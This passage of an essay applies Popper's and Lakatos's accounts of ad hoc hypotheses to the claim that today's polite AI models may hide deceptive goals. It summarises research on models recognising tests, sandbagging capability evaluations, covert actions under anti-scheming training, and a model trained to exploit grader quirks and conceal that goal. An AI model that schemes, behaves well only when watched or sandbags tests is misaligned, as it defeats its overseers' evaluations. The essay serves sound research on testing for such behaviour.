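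Some commenters replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist. He answered, in effect, that we know a great deal about how atoms and chemical reactions behave, and that he had seen no comparable reason to expect AI to reach one predictable end.

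Another commenter took a middle position. People who forecast the climate of 2100 nearly always have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 as well, though they don't claim to know tomorrow's weather. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can generally say where it will appear in the sky on the way, even if she can't say what colour it is. By this standard, it is fair to ask defenders of the core thesis how deception should change as models become more capable, since that is what their explanation is about, but we shouldn't blame them for failing to foresee chatbots.

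### Is one side more testable than the other?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that it only makes sense to call a theory unfalsifiable relative to another theory. If X and Y predict the same observations until some date, nothing we see before then can favour one over the other. A sceptic who says "X is unfalsifiable, therefore not X" is therefore mistaken. She should say that she found X less plausible to begin with and expects no evidence to change her mind for now.

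Kokotajlo did think that complaints about falsifiability could be useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers avoid saying anything their customers could prove wrong, while good forecasters look for disagreements with others and bet on them. He thought MIRI did this better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI.

Martin Randall answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. He gave the example of two theories, one that Jesus will return and the other that he won't. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the second theory, but if he doesn't, that refutes neither, because he might return the day after. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects a return should give some probability to its happening tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the first theory, and enough such days would nearly refute it.

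This reply works only if the believer gives dates. Suppose Tom thinks that if the core thesis is true, each new generation of models has a 10% chance of openly turning on its developers, given that earlier generations have not. Under Ruth's rival thesis, the chance is zero. If Tom starts out 50% confident in the core thesis and five generations pass quietly, his confidence should fall to about 37%. But if he always expects the models to turn a few generations later, the quiet generations never lower his confidence.

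Kokotajlo and Randall are both right, because they mean different things by falsifiability. Kokotajlo is asking whether the evidence we have can favour one theory over another. If Bostrom's treacherous turn and the rival thesis that good behaviour usually conceals nothing both predict polite chatbots, then polite chatbots don't favour either, and critics who count them as support for the rival thesis are claiming too much. Randall is asking whether any observation could refute each theory. In that sense, the rival thesis is more falsifiable than a version of the core thesis that doesn't specify when to expect trouble. An AI that took over after years of good behaviour would be strong evidence against the rival thesis, but no number of years without trouble would refute that version of the core thesis.

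Randall also looked at whether older predictions had been risky. He extracted claims from MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, including the claim that an AI can be charismatic. Few people believed this in 2007, and it turned out to be right. But it would not have been refuted if the chatbots of 2025 had lacked charisma, since a later AI might still have been charismatic. Much early writing about the treacherous turn similarly argues that an AI could behave well while weak, without predicting that any particular AI will.

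### Should the date matter?

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it, which means the evidence was already known when the theory was devised. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* borrows an illustration from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which one archer hits a bullseye and another hits a blank wall, then paints a bullseye around the arrow.

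The main argument for predictivism is that a theorist can't fudge her theory to fit a result she doesn't yet know. If she does know the result, she has a motive to force the theory to give it, even if that damages the theory. Chemists once thought that burning substances release a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, though nothing else anyone knew about matter suggested this. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* (2024), calls this argument the ad hoc-ness avoidance rationale. It holds that a successful prediction of something new guarantees that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it.

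John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes was kinder, arguing that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the theory stronger. If the theory was only a guess, he thought, proposing it first adds nothing. By this reasoning, Bostrom's argument for the capability explanation, which covers why a weak schemer would cooperate, would be just as good if he had first published it in 2024.

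Some historical cases also fit predictivism poorly. Einstein's theory explained a movement of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years, and hardly anyone thinks this counted for less because the movement was already known. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light that turned out to predict a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. This surprising prediction came true, but the philosopher John Worrall argued that the judges paid more attention to how well Fresnel explained diffraction patterns they already knew.

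A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes the case for prediction seem stronger. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records them and predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so she almost certainly has some method.

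Marc Lange changed one detail of the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. If both people then say the next will be tails, we have little reason to trust one over the other, because we can see the pattern ourselves. This suggests the order of events matters mostly when we can't inspect the reasons behind a claim.

That seems to me too quick as a general rule for science, but it is useful here.

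The missing-opportunity reading rests on an argument that anyone can check by comparing what a schemer gains from acting now with what it gains from waiting, so it matters little whether the argument came before the evidence. The timing matters more for the missing-skill reading, which depends on a judgement about how able a particular model is. A defender who already knows that the model behaved well can easily judge it a little less able than he otherwise would.

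### What scientists think

Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science. All had a doctorate or were studying for one. He asked which is better evidence for a theory: new phenomena it correctly predicts, known phenomena it explains, or neither.

| Better evidence | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
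| Known phenomena explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Neither, they count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |

About 44% of the natural and social scientists combined preferred prediction, making it the most popular answer. Schindler suggests that social scientists may value prediction less because their subject matter is so complex that it is hard to predict reliably, or that they may just value it less than they should.

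Schindler also asked about ad hoc hypotheses directly. Only about a quarter of the scientists in each group, and fewer of the philosophers, thought that nobody should ever use them. Most people in all three groups would sometimes allow them, for example if they were testable, if there was no alternative, or if scientists used them only temporarily and were open about it. About 60% of both groups of scientists and 67.5% of the philosophers agreed that a lack of independent empirical support is a way to recognise an ad hoc hypothesis. Agreement was lowest, at around 40%, for a criterion close to his own account, that the hypothesis doesn't cohere well with what we know.

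The scientists who volunteered for the survey may not be typical, and what they say may differ from what they do when a theory they favour is in trouble. Scientists' opinions also can't settle whether prediction should count for more. But the results make it hard to claim that scientists dismiss an explanation just because it came after the evidence.

### An old idea and a new diagnosis

Suppose a 2014 medical textbook describes an infection that causes no symptoms for the first few weeks. In 2023 a doctor examines a man who feels well and tells him that he has it. When he objects that he has no symptoms, she shows him the textbook. This proves that she did not invent the symptomless stage to win the argument, but it does not show that he is infected, because she could have said the same to any healthy person.

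The general idea behind the capability explanation, that a weak system with bad goals might behave well, is older than large language models. The claim that a particular model behaves well because it is weak is a diagnosis that has to be dated separately. Bostrom, Hubinger and colleagues, and Cotra wrote before ChatGPT, but none predicted that a particular model would be polite because it lacked a particular ability. Carlsmith wrote after people had seen how the chatbots of 2023 behaved, so his conditions can count as a prediction only for later models, and only if someone states in advance which condition a given model will fail.

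Defenders deserve credit for the general idea, because it came before ChatGPT and nobody could have adjusted it to fit. They deserve much less credit for the diagnosis of the 2023 models, because anyone who made it after seeing how the models behaved could choose whichever interpretation fitted and set the threshold for deception just above the latest release.

Tom could earn more credit with the next model by writing down and dating his reading and his threshold before its release. If he was wrong, Ruth could show him the dated note.

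An explanation that comes after the evidence may still be correct. Le Verrier's came late too, and people rarely propose an auxiliary hypothesis before they have a problem to solve. His proposal was respectable because astronomers could check it.

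## Testing the capability claim apart from the good behaviour

Le Verrier's planet should have been visible through a telescope regardless of how Uranus moved. Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation, wanted every auxiliary hypothesis to offer an independent check like this. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (Bamford, 1989) reproduces an imaginary conversation he used to make the point. One person asks why the sea is so rough today, and another answers that Neptune, the sea god, is very angry. When the first person asks for evidence, the second replies that the sea is very rough, and that it is always rough when Neptune is angry.

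The capability explanation is just as empty if Tom's only evidence that the assistant on Ruth's phone cannot deceive her is that it behaves well. He needs separate evidence about the assistant's abilities, goals or opportunities.

### Popper's rule

In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that a theory makes claims about the world only by ruling things out. "All ravens are black" rules out a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. A theory that ruled out nothing would fit any observation. When something happens that a theory rules out, its defenders can always add an assumption, or auxiliary hypothesis, that removes the conflict. But if the assumption does nothing else, the amended theory rules out less than the original did. Popper therefore accepted an auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the whole system more testable. The hypothesis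 that Neptune existed seems to pass this test easily, because the amended theory ruled out finding a certain patch of sky empty, while the old one predicted nothing in particular there.

Popper admitted that logic cannot force anyone to follow this rule, so scientists have to decide to follow it. He quoted a remark from the chemist Joseph Black's lectures, published in 1803, that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena". ("Nice" here means precise.)

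Defenders can save a theory by adding assumptions, but also by changing what its words mean or calling the experimenter unreliable. Popper forbade quiet changes of meaning, which are easy to make with the word "capable". If a defender first uses it for a model that can recognise a test, and later for one that could deceive a whole company for a year, he has changed his theory and should say so. Popper did allow some harmless exceptions, such as attributing a single unrepeatable measurement to error. Likewise, nobody needs to revise a theory of AI because a chatbot once gave a garbled answer.

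### The contraction hypothesis

Popper took his example of a bad auxiliary from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium, the aether, as sound travels through air. The Earth circles the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so they expected it to be moving through the aether too. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along perpendicular arms to mirrors and back, and recombined them. The recombined light forms a pattern of bright and dark bands, which shifts if the difference between the halves' arrival times changes.

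Let L be the length of each arm, c the speed of light through the aether, and v the speed of the apparatus. The aether theory gives these times for the round trip:

along the direction of motion: (2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)

across the direction of motion: (2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

The trip along the direction of motion takes slightly longer. When Michelson and Morley turned the apparatus, the arms swapped orientations, so the bands should have shifted. They saw no shift close to the expected size.

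George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately suggested that a body moving through the aether shrinks in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Shortening L by this factor in the first formula makes the two times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, a metre rod would shrink by about five millionths of a millimetre. Nobody could check this with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink as well.

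Popper wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that he was wrong. Giovanelli, in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, describes his argument, which relied on an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published in 1932, before Popper's book came out. Their apparatus had arms of different lengths, L₁ and L₂. If the arms contract as Lorentz supposed, the difference between the two round-trip times is

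(2(L₁ − L₂)/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

With equal arms this is zero at any speed, which is why Michelson and Morley could not have detected it. With unequal arms it depends on v. The Earth's speed through the aether should vary as the planet turns and circles the Sun, so the bands should drift, but Kennedy and Thorndike did not find the drift.

The contraction hypothesis was therefore testable, and its original form was false. Its defenders could still add that moving clocks run slow by the same factor. A light source is a kind of clock, so a moving source would emit waves at longer intervals, and the number of waves that fit into the time difference would no longer depend on v. Giovanelli reports that Grünbaum showed this "doubly-amended theory" fits all the optical experiments that support Einstein's special relativity.

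Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote, but added that the contraction hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity and so might illustrate degrees of ad hocness. Physicists at the time disliked the hypothesis. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, quotes Einstein complaining of "ad hoc contrived hypotheses" and Michelson finding it "rather artificial". Lorentz admitted that it looked far-fetched at first. But Schindler also quotes the historian Gerald Holton as saying that nobody treated its new predictions as tests that would decide whether to accept it. *The magic of ad hoc solutions* makes the broader claim that nothing in the scientific literature suggests scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc for lacking testable consequences. So the physicists were probably not complaining about the fault Popper described, though it may be a real one.

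### How different must the test be?

Bamford thinks Popper and his followers confused what a hypothesis is for with what it implies. If you guess that a friend is late because her car broke down, you only mean to explain her lateness. But if you are right, the breakdown also explains the grease on her sleeve and how she came to know a mechanic in a part of town she rarely visits. A hypothesis has no further testable consequences only if it is logically equivalent to what it explains, and hardly any are. Even the hypothesis that the sea is rough because Neptune is angry has such consequences. He cannot be angry and placid at once, so the sea should never be half rough and half smooth.

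Bamford also argues that an amendment can make a theory less testable without being faulty. He discusses a textbook example by Alan Chalmers, in which bread from a French village, made in the normal way, poisons most of the people who eat it. If we amend "all bread nourishes" to "all bread except that batch nourishes", the new claim rules out less than the old one. But anyone who accepts the new claim also believes that the batch did not nourish, and together the two beliefs rule out as much as the old claim did and are closer to the truth.

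Even the Neptune hypothesis may fail Popper's rule. Before 1846 astronomers assumed that a certain number of planets noticeably disturbed Uranus, and Le Verrier raised the number by one. Bamford points out that neither assumption has more content than the other. In *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, Worrall (2003) sets out Grünbaum's more general version of this problem. Because the old and new systems contradict each other, each implies something the other denies, so neither can have all the other's consequences. Popper also proposed measuring a theory's content as 1 minus its probability, but he thought that every universal theory has probability zero, which would give them all the same content. Worrall agrees that Popper's own definitions cannot be saved, but he still thinks there is something right in the idea behind them.

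The capability explanation exempts today's models from the core thesis much as the new claim about bread exempts the French batch. Counting the thesis's predictions before and after adding the exemption won't tell us whether it is legitimate. It would be better to test whether today's models are unable to deceive, using evidence other than their good behaviour, just as we would test the flour to find out what was wrong with the bread.

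An explanation needs more than just any further consequence, though. In the nineteenth century Philip Gosse tried to reconcile fossils with a recent creation, and a crude version of his idea says that God put fossils in the rocks to test our faith. Schindler credits the philosopher Eric Barnes with pointing out that this idea, taken as a claim about all fossils, predicts that those still in the ground will look much like those we have. They do, but that is not good evidence for it. Schindler grants that one might ask for evidence of a significantly different kind. By that standard, the politeness of next year's chatbot is not independent evidence that chatbots are unable to deceive, because it is the same kind of evidence as the politeness of today's.

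People can disagree about whether two kinds of evidence are different enough to count as independent. Laymon (1980), in *Independent Testability*, argued that Grünbaum had not shown the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment to be independent of Michelson and Morley's. He argued that the experiment could not test the aether theory without the contraction, given its practical limitations, and that if we ignore those limitations, it becomes a version of the earlier experiment. With AI models, a test of whether they refrain from lying would be too close to the good behaviour that needs explaining. A test of whether they can keep a lie consistent when asked to is different, because a perfectly honest model could pass it.

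### Measuring the skill

A model that cannot detect when it is being observed will have difficulty behaving well only under observation. Researchers can measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, without waiting for a model to deceive anyone.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell the two apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The best score on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task was 0.95.

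In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five yes-or-no questions chosen for that model and averaged the answers. The twelve models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best in every closed-source family. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than it did in Needham and colleagues' study, but the transcripts were different, so this doesn't mean it got worse.

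These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues do not measure whether it thinks about tests unprompted, but they cite other work on that question. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on some evaluations. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

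Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI describe training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written rule against covert actions before acting. In tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert actions. So the training may have improved the models less than the figures suggest.

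The result counts directly against the claim that models are too unaware of their situation to adjust their behaviour to it. It does not show that they have hidden goals, just as slowing down at the sight of a police car does not show that a driver has criminal plans.

Deception over months would also require long-range planning. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business, where they had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Some models made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it made serious mistakes, such as misreading delivery schedules or forgetting orders, and then rarely recovered. A model that fails this way would be bad at sustaining a long deception. However, models have become much better at long tasks since early 2025, so the result supports not-a for the models of that time but is little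 evidence for or against a₂₀₂₆.

### Arguments from inability

Developers use the same claim to justify releasing their models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several forms, including the inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence comes mostly from tests that the model fails.

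Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an argument of this sort about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They built five tests of stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of situational awareness, the ability to reason about oneself and one's circumstances and use the conclusions. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the leading models they tested at the time showed a worrying level of either ability.

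If a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot scheme, and the next model passes the tests of scheming ability, the developer has to drop that argument and find another reason to think the new model safe. The missing-skill reading is therefore testable in practice as well as in principle, because people have said which results would refute it and have run the tests. The same results would refute the claim that a model cannot yet scheme whether it appears in a developer's safety case, where it is reassuring, or in a defence of the core thesis, where it is worrying.

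The broad claim that models understand too little about their situation to treat tests and real use differently no longer holds for the strongest models. The scores that Li and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with it, and developers have released stronger models since. It may still be true, more narrowly, that no current model can carry out a long deception and hide it from people looking for it. Telling tests from real use is only part of that skill, and none of the awareness studies measures the rest.

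Like the contraction hypothesis, the broad claim was testable and turned out to be false, so it is not ad hoc by Popper's criterion. Retreating to the narrower claim is also legitimate if the defender says what would refute it. But a defender who responds to every failed test by naming some harder skill that the models still lack is doing what Popper warned against.

### Misleading scores

A model may deliberately score low on a capability test. Apollo Research found in 2024 that some models did worse on arithmetic tests when given a reason not to do well. Li and colleagues have to assume that models answer their questions honestly, but a scheming model would have a good reason to say that it couldn't tell a test from real use.

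If Tom says that a model's low score is sandbagging, he can no longer say that the model lacks the skill to scheme, because a model that fails a test on purpose has recognised the test, worked out what its examiners want to know and decided to mislead them. He has to move to the missing-opportunity reading and accept what follows from it. Researchers can also look for sandbagging by changing what the model stands to gain from a good score, or by checking whether it fails test problems that it solves easily elsewhere.

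A model can also score badly because the questions don't suit it. Needham and colleagues chose five questions mainly for how well they worked on one model, GPT-4.1, and then used them on all the others. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set like this could understate a model's score by up to 0.08. They also found that all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, whatever their content. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Part of what looks like awareness may therefore be familiarity with a style of writing.

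A high score can also mislead because the skill a test measures may not be the skill deception needs. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests as tests and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 would allow. If only one conversation in a thousand is a test, a conversation the model doesn't flag has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being one. But a scheming model needs to judge the rare conversations that seem to offer an opportunity, such as an unguarded password, and researchers like to build tests that look just like those. If half of such conversations are tests, an unflagged one still has a 1 in 5 chance of being a test.

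That chance limits the probability of success to 0.8, even if the model could not fail in a real case. In the invented figures used earlier to show when defection is worthwhile, 0.8 is enough for the large attempt, which needed 0.40, or 0.60 if the model expected a better chance later. It falls just short of the 0.82 needed for the small deception whose discovery would ruin a larger plan. The same level of awareness can therefore be enough for one kind of deception but not for another, so a defender who says that models lack the skill should specify which kind of deception they mean.

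### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers cannot use tests of skill to distinguish the missing-goal reading from the missing-opportunity reading, because a very capable model might have no goal worth deceiving for. For that, they need evidence about what is going on inside the model.

Marks and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested whether people could get such evidence. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to have a secret goal. They gave it invented documents describing quirks of the automatic grader that scores models in training. For example, the grader supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks and not to admit doing so. The model began to exploit other quirks that it had only read about, which suggests that it had picked up a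 general aim of getting high scores from the grader as well as a few odd habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its goal was. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. Some of the successful methods used a tool that matches patterns of activity inside the network to recognisable ideas, while others searched the training data. The model also revealed more about its goal when the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation.

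The experiment shows that a model can have a goal that it conceals in conversation but that people can still discover. This makes both readings easier to test. Thorough audits should find no long-range goals if today's models have none, and should sometimes find them if the models are hiding them. These predictions go beyond the good behaviour that both readings already explain.

But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. The teams knew there was something to look for. The model had learned its goal from documents that mentioned the grader's quirks by name, so anyone with the training data could search for them. An accidental goal might leave no such trace, and might not match any idea the auditors would recognise. Planting a goal also lets researchers check whether an audit found the right answer, which they could not do with an ordinary model.

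Ruth might be 50% confident that a model has a hidden goal before an audit finds nothing. If audits detect three in four such goals and never raise false alarms, her confidence should fall to 20%. If they detect only one in ten, it should fall only to about 47%. She can't tell from audits' success with planted goals which detection rate is closer to the truth for goals that nobody planted. The record of the four teams doesn't settle this either, because they all examined the same model. Researchers could make these tests a better guide to unplanted goals by planting goals in more natural ways, and by auditing ordinary models alongside the altered ones without telling the teams which are which.

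### Testing for a missing opportunity

Researchers could test the missing-opportunity reading by giving a model a seemingly safe chance to act on a hidden goal. But as models get better at recognising tests, we learn less when they decline. The evidence that weakened the missing-skill reading therefore also makes the missing-opportunity reading harder to test.

Researchers may be able to get around this by changing whether a model suspects a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity, then strengthened or suppressed them, which changed the model's behaviour. If researchers could reliably prevent suspicion, they could learn much more from how a model responds to a tempting opportunity. If it still declined across many different kinds of opportunity, it would be hard to describe it as merely waiting. The method isn't yet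 good enough to settle the matter, since suppressing one sign of suspicion might leave others untouched, or damage the model in ways that change its behaviour for unrelated reasons. But it does offer a way to test this reading without waiting for a catastrophe.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks a defender who refuses all such tests must accept serious consequences. In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compares Bostrom's treacherous turn with sceptical theism, a reply to the problem of evil. Suppose a fawn dies slowly in a forest fire, and nobody ever knows. An atheist says a good and all-powerful God would not allow such pointless suffering. A sceptical theist answers that God's reasons may be beyond our understanding, so our failure to see the point of the suffering is no evidence that it has none.

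Critics object that this answer raises doubts about much else. If God may have unknowable reasons for anything, he may have unknowable reasons to deceive us about the age of the Earth, and we can't be sure that we should have saved the fawn. Danaher sees the same danger in the treacherous turn. If an advanced AI would behave well in testing whatever its goals, it is hard to see how any amount of testing could reassure us, and we may begin to wonder about the machines we already trust. Danaher thinks this could be a reductio ad absurdum of the argument or a further reason to worry about AI. He concludes that the debate needs clearer standards for how much weight to give to mere possibilities.

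A defender of the core thesis can reply that AI models are not much like God. Nobody can inspect God's reasons, but researchers can examine and alter a model's internal activity, and run the same model thousands of times in slightly different situations. An all-powerful deceiver could fake the results of every test, whereas a model has particular abilities that people can measure, and a weak model will make mistakes. The suspicion also applies only to systems that understand their situation and whose training might have given them long-range goals, which rules out machines like pocket calculators.

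This reply works for defenders who accept the tests as evidence. If a defender says that a clean audit would lower her confidence, and roughly by how much, she is no longer relying on reasons beyond our understanding. But if she says after each clean audit that the goal must be hidden deeper than the auditors looked, Danaher's comparison fits her well.

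## Checking for new predictions and whether they came true

Le Verrier's defence of Newton's theory led astronomers to a planet they had never noticed. The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos thought every good amendment to a theory should do something similar. The amended theory had to be testable, but it also had to predict something new, and some of its new predictions had to come true.

Lakatos also had a personal stake in the matter. He had been a Stalinist as a young man and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), later wanted a standard that would put Soviet Marxism outside science. Marxism became his favourite example of a theory gone wrong, but his standard doesn't depend on whether he judged Marxism fairly.

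### Research programmes

Lakatos thought Popper was wrong to ask whether a particular theory was scientific, because scientists constantly amend their theories and every theory conflicts with some observation from the day someone proposes it. He judged research programmes instead. A research programme is a series of theories that share central claims, which he called its hard core. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters agree to keep the hard core and change the auxiliary hypotheses around it, which he called the protective belt. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for which problems to work on and what kind of auxiliary hypothesis to try next. When a planet strays from its predicted path, the plan in Newton's programme is to look for another body pulling on it, and Le Verrier followed this plan when he proposed Neptune.

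The core thesis can be the hard core of such a programme, with a protective belt of assumptions about what today's models can do, what they want and how much misbehaviour people would catch. The capability explanation is a change to the belt. Lakatos would not object to protecting the thesis this way, but he would ask what the programme went on to predict.

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts an unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A series that isn't both is degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and part of a comet's path to work out when and where the comet would return, and it came back as he had calculated. Nobody could have made so exact a prediction from Descartes's rival theory, in which a swirling fluid carries the planets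 around the Sun.

According to Lakatos, Marxists began with bold predictions. They expected workers to become poorer, the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrial country, and socialist countries to have no conflicts of interest with one another. When workers became richer instead, Marxists explained it with a theory of imperialism, and they also explained why the first revolution happened in industrially backward Russia. Lakatos complained that they devised all these explanations after the event and that none led to a new discovery.

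Lakatos also thought that a bad record alone could not refute a theory. He thought a theory falls only when someone proposes a better one. The new theory must predict facts that the old one forbids or makes improbable, explain everything the old one got right, and turn out to be correct about some of the new facts. Critics who want to use Lakatos against the core thesis therefore need to show that a rival does better. The obvious rival is the thesis that training yields roughly the dispositions it rewards.

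### Three ways to be ad hoc

Lakatos distinguished three ways an amendment to a theory can be ad hoc. It is ad hoc₁ if it predicts nothing new, and ad hoc₂ if it makes new predictions but none of them comes true. It is ad hoc₃ if it avoids both faults but merely patches the theory instead of following the research programme's own plan of development.

The capability explanation is ad hoc₁ if a defender says only that today's models are too weak to misbehave and adds nothing about what stronger ones will do. The Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc₂ because Le Verrier predicted a planet and nobody found it. "Ad hoc" is an odd label for a respectable guess that turned out wrong, so it makes more sense to read ad hoc₂ as a criticism of the programme's record than of the person who made the guess.

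Lakatos found a patch in the later history of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. The theory's formula for the light that certain molecules emit contained the term m². When experiments disagreed, Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the results, but nothing in the theory had suggested the change. Wolfgang Pauli dealt with a different problem much better. Some lines that the theory predicted in the light from atoms never appeared, and Pauli explained their absence with a new principle about which states electrons can occupy. His principle also reshaped the theory of the periodic table and led to previously unknown facts.

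The general capability explanation does well by this third standard. Bostrom had argued in 2014 that a weak AI with bad goals would cooperate, so defenders who said the same about chatbots were following an existing plan. But someone like Tom is patching his explanation when he says that models lack the skill to deceive, then the goal, then the opportunity, as each experiment goes against him.

Counting new predictions has a well-known weakness, because a hypothesis can gain them from an unrelated claim. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis (2016) joins the hypothesis that Zeus lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is angry to the claim that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared. The combined hypothesis makes correct, testable predictions about falling objects, but it explains thunderbolts no better than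 before. Votsis calls a hypothesis monstrous, after the creature in *Frankenstein*, to the extent that its parts are unrelated. Roughly, evidence for one part of a monstrous hypothesis has no bearing on the other part.

A defender of the core thesis could pad it with an extra claim in the same way, perhaps without noticing. Suppose she says that models have hidden goals and that they will get better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues found that models have got better at recognising tests. But anyone who expected models to improve in general would have expected this, whether or not models have hidden goals, so it is not a successful prediction of the core thesis.

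### Fossils and forgotten catastrophes

The Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse tried to reconcile fossils with a recent creation. According to National Geographic's *P.H. Gosse’s Failure to Untie the Geological Knot*, he proposed that the bones of extinct animals might have been in the ground from the moment of creation and never have belonged to a living creature. This was more careful than the crude story that God was testing our faith, but it would fit any fossils we found, or none at all.

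The philosopher John Worrall explains the problem by distinguishing conditional from unconditional support. Fossils give conditional support to Gosse's version of the creation story, because anyone who believes in a recent creation has to accept that it included the fossils. But they give no unconditional support to the idea of a recent creation, because nothing in that idea suggested that there would be fossils. Gosse added them to his theory because they had already been found.

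The good behaviour of chatbots can support the capability explanation if we assume the core thesis. If the thesis is true and chatbots still behave well, then they probably lack the skill, the goal or the opportunity to deceive. This inference is sound, but a defender who then counts the good behaviour as evidence for the thesis is using the same observation twice.

Predicting more of the same doesn't help either, as Gosse could have done for fossils still in the ground. In Lakatos's example, if we already know that one swan is white, the theory that all swans are white makes no progress by predicting that the next will be white too. A defender makes the same kind of prediction by saying that today's chatbots are polite because they are weak, so next month's, which will be about as weak, will also be polite.

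Worrall found an even purer case in the work of Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a huge comet had broken away from Jupiter, passed close to the Earth several times and eventually become the planet Venus. Its visits supposedly parted the Red Sea and brought down the walls of Jericho. Other peoples who kept records at the time should have recorded such disasters, but several did not. Velikovsky replied that these peoples had found the events so traumatic that they forgot them, and he attributed this amnesia to exactly those cultures whose records mentioned no catastrophe.

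If Tom's only evidence that a model is too weak to deceive is that it behaved well, he will attribute weakness to exactly those models that behave well. But his claim differs from Velikovsky's in an important way, because Ruth can test whether the model can deceive, while nobody can go back and examine an ancient scribe's memory.

Grünbaum had objected that an amended theory never simply contains its predecessor. Worrall therefore counts correct observational predictions instead of comparing total content, and he excludes any data that the theorist used to build the amendment. The Neptune hypothesis passes this test because Le Verrier built it from the orbit of Uranus and it then correctly predicted something else. Velikovsky's amnesia hypothesis correctly implies that certain cultures left no records of a catastrophe, but it fails the test because he built it from those missing records.

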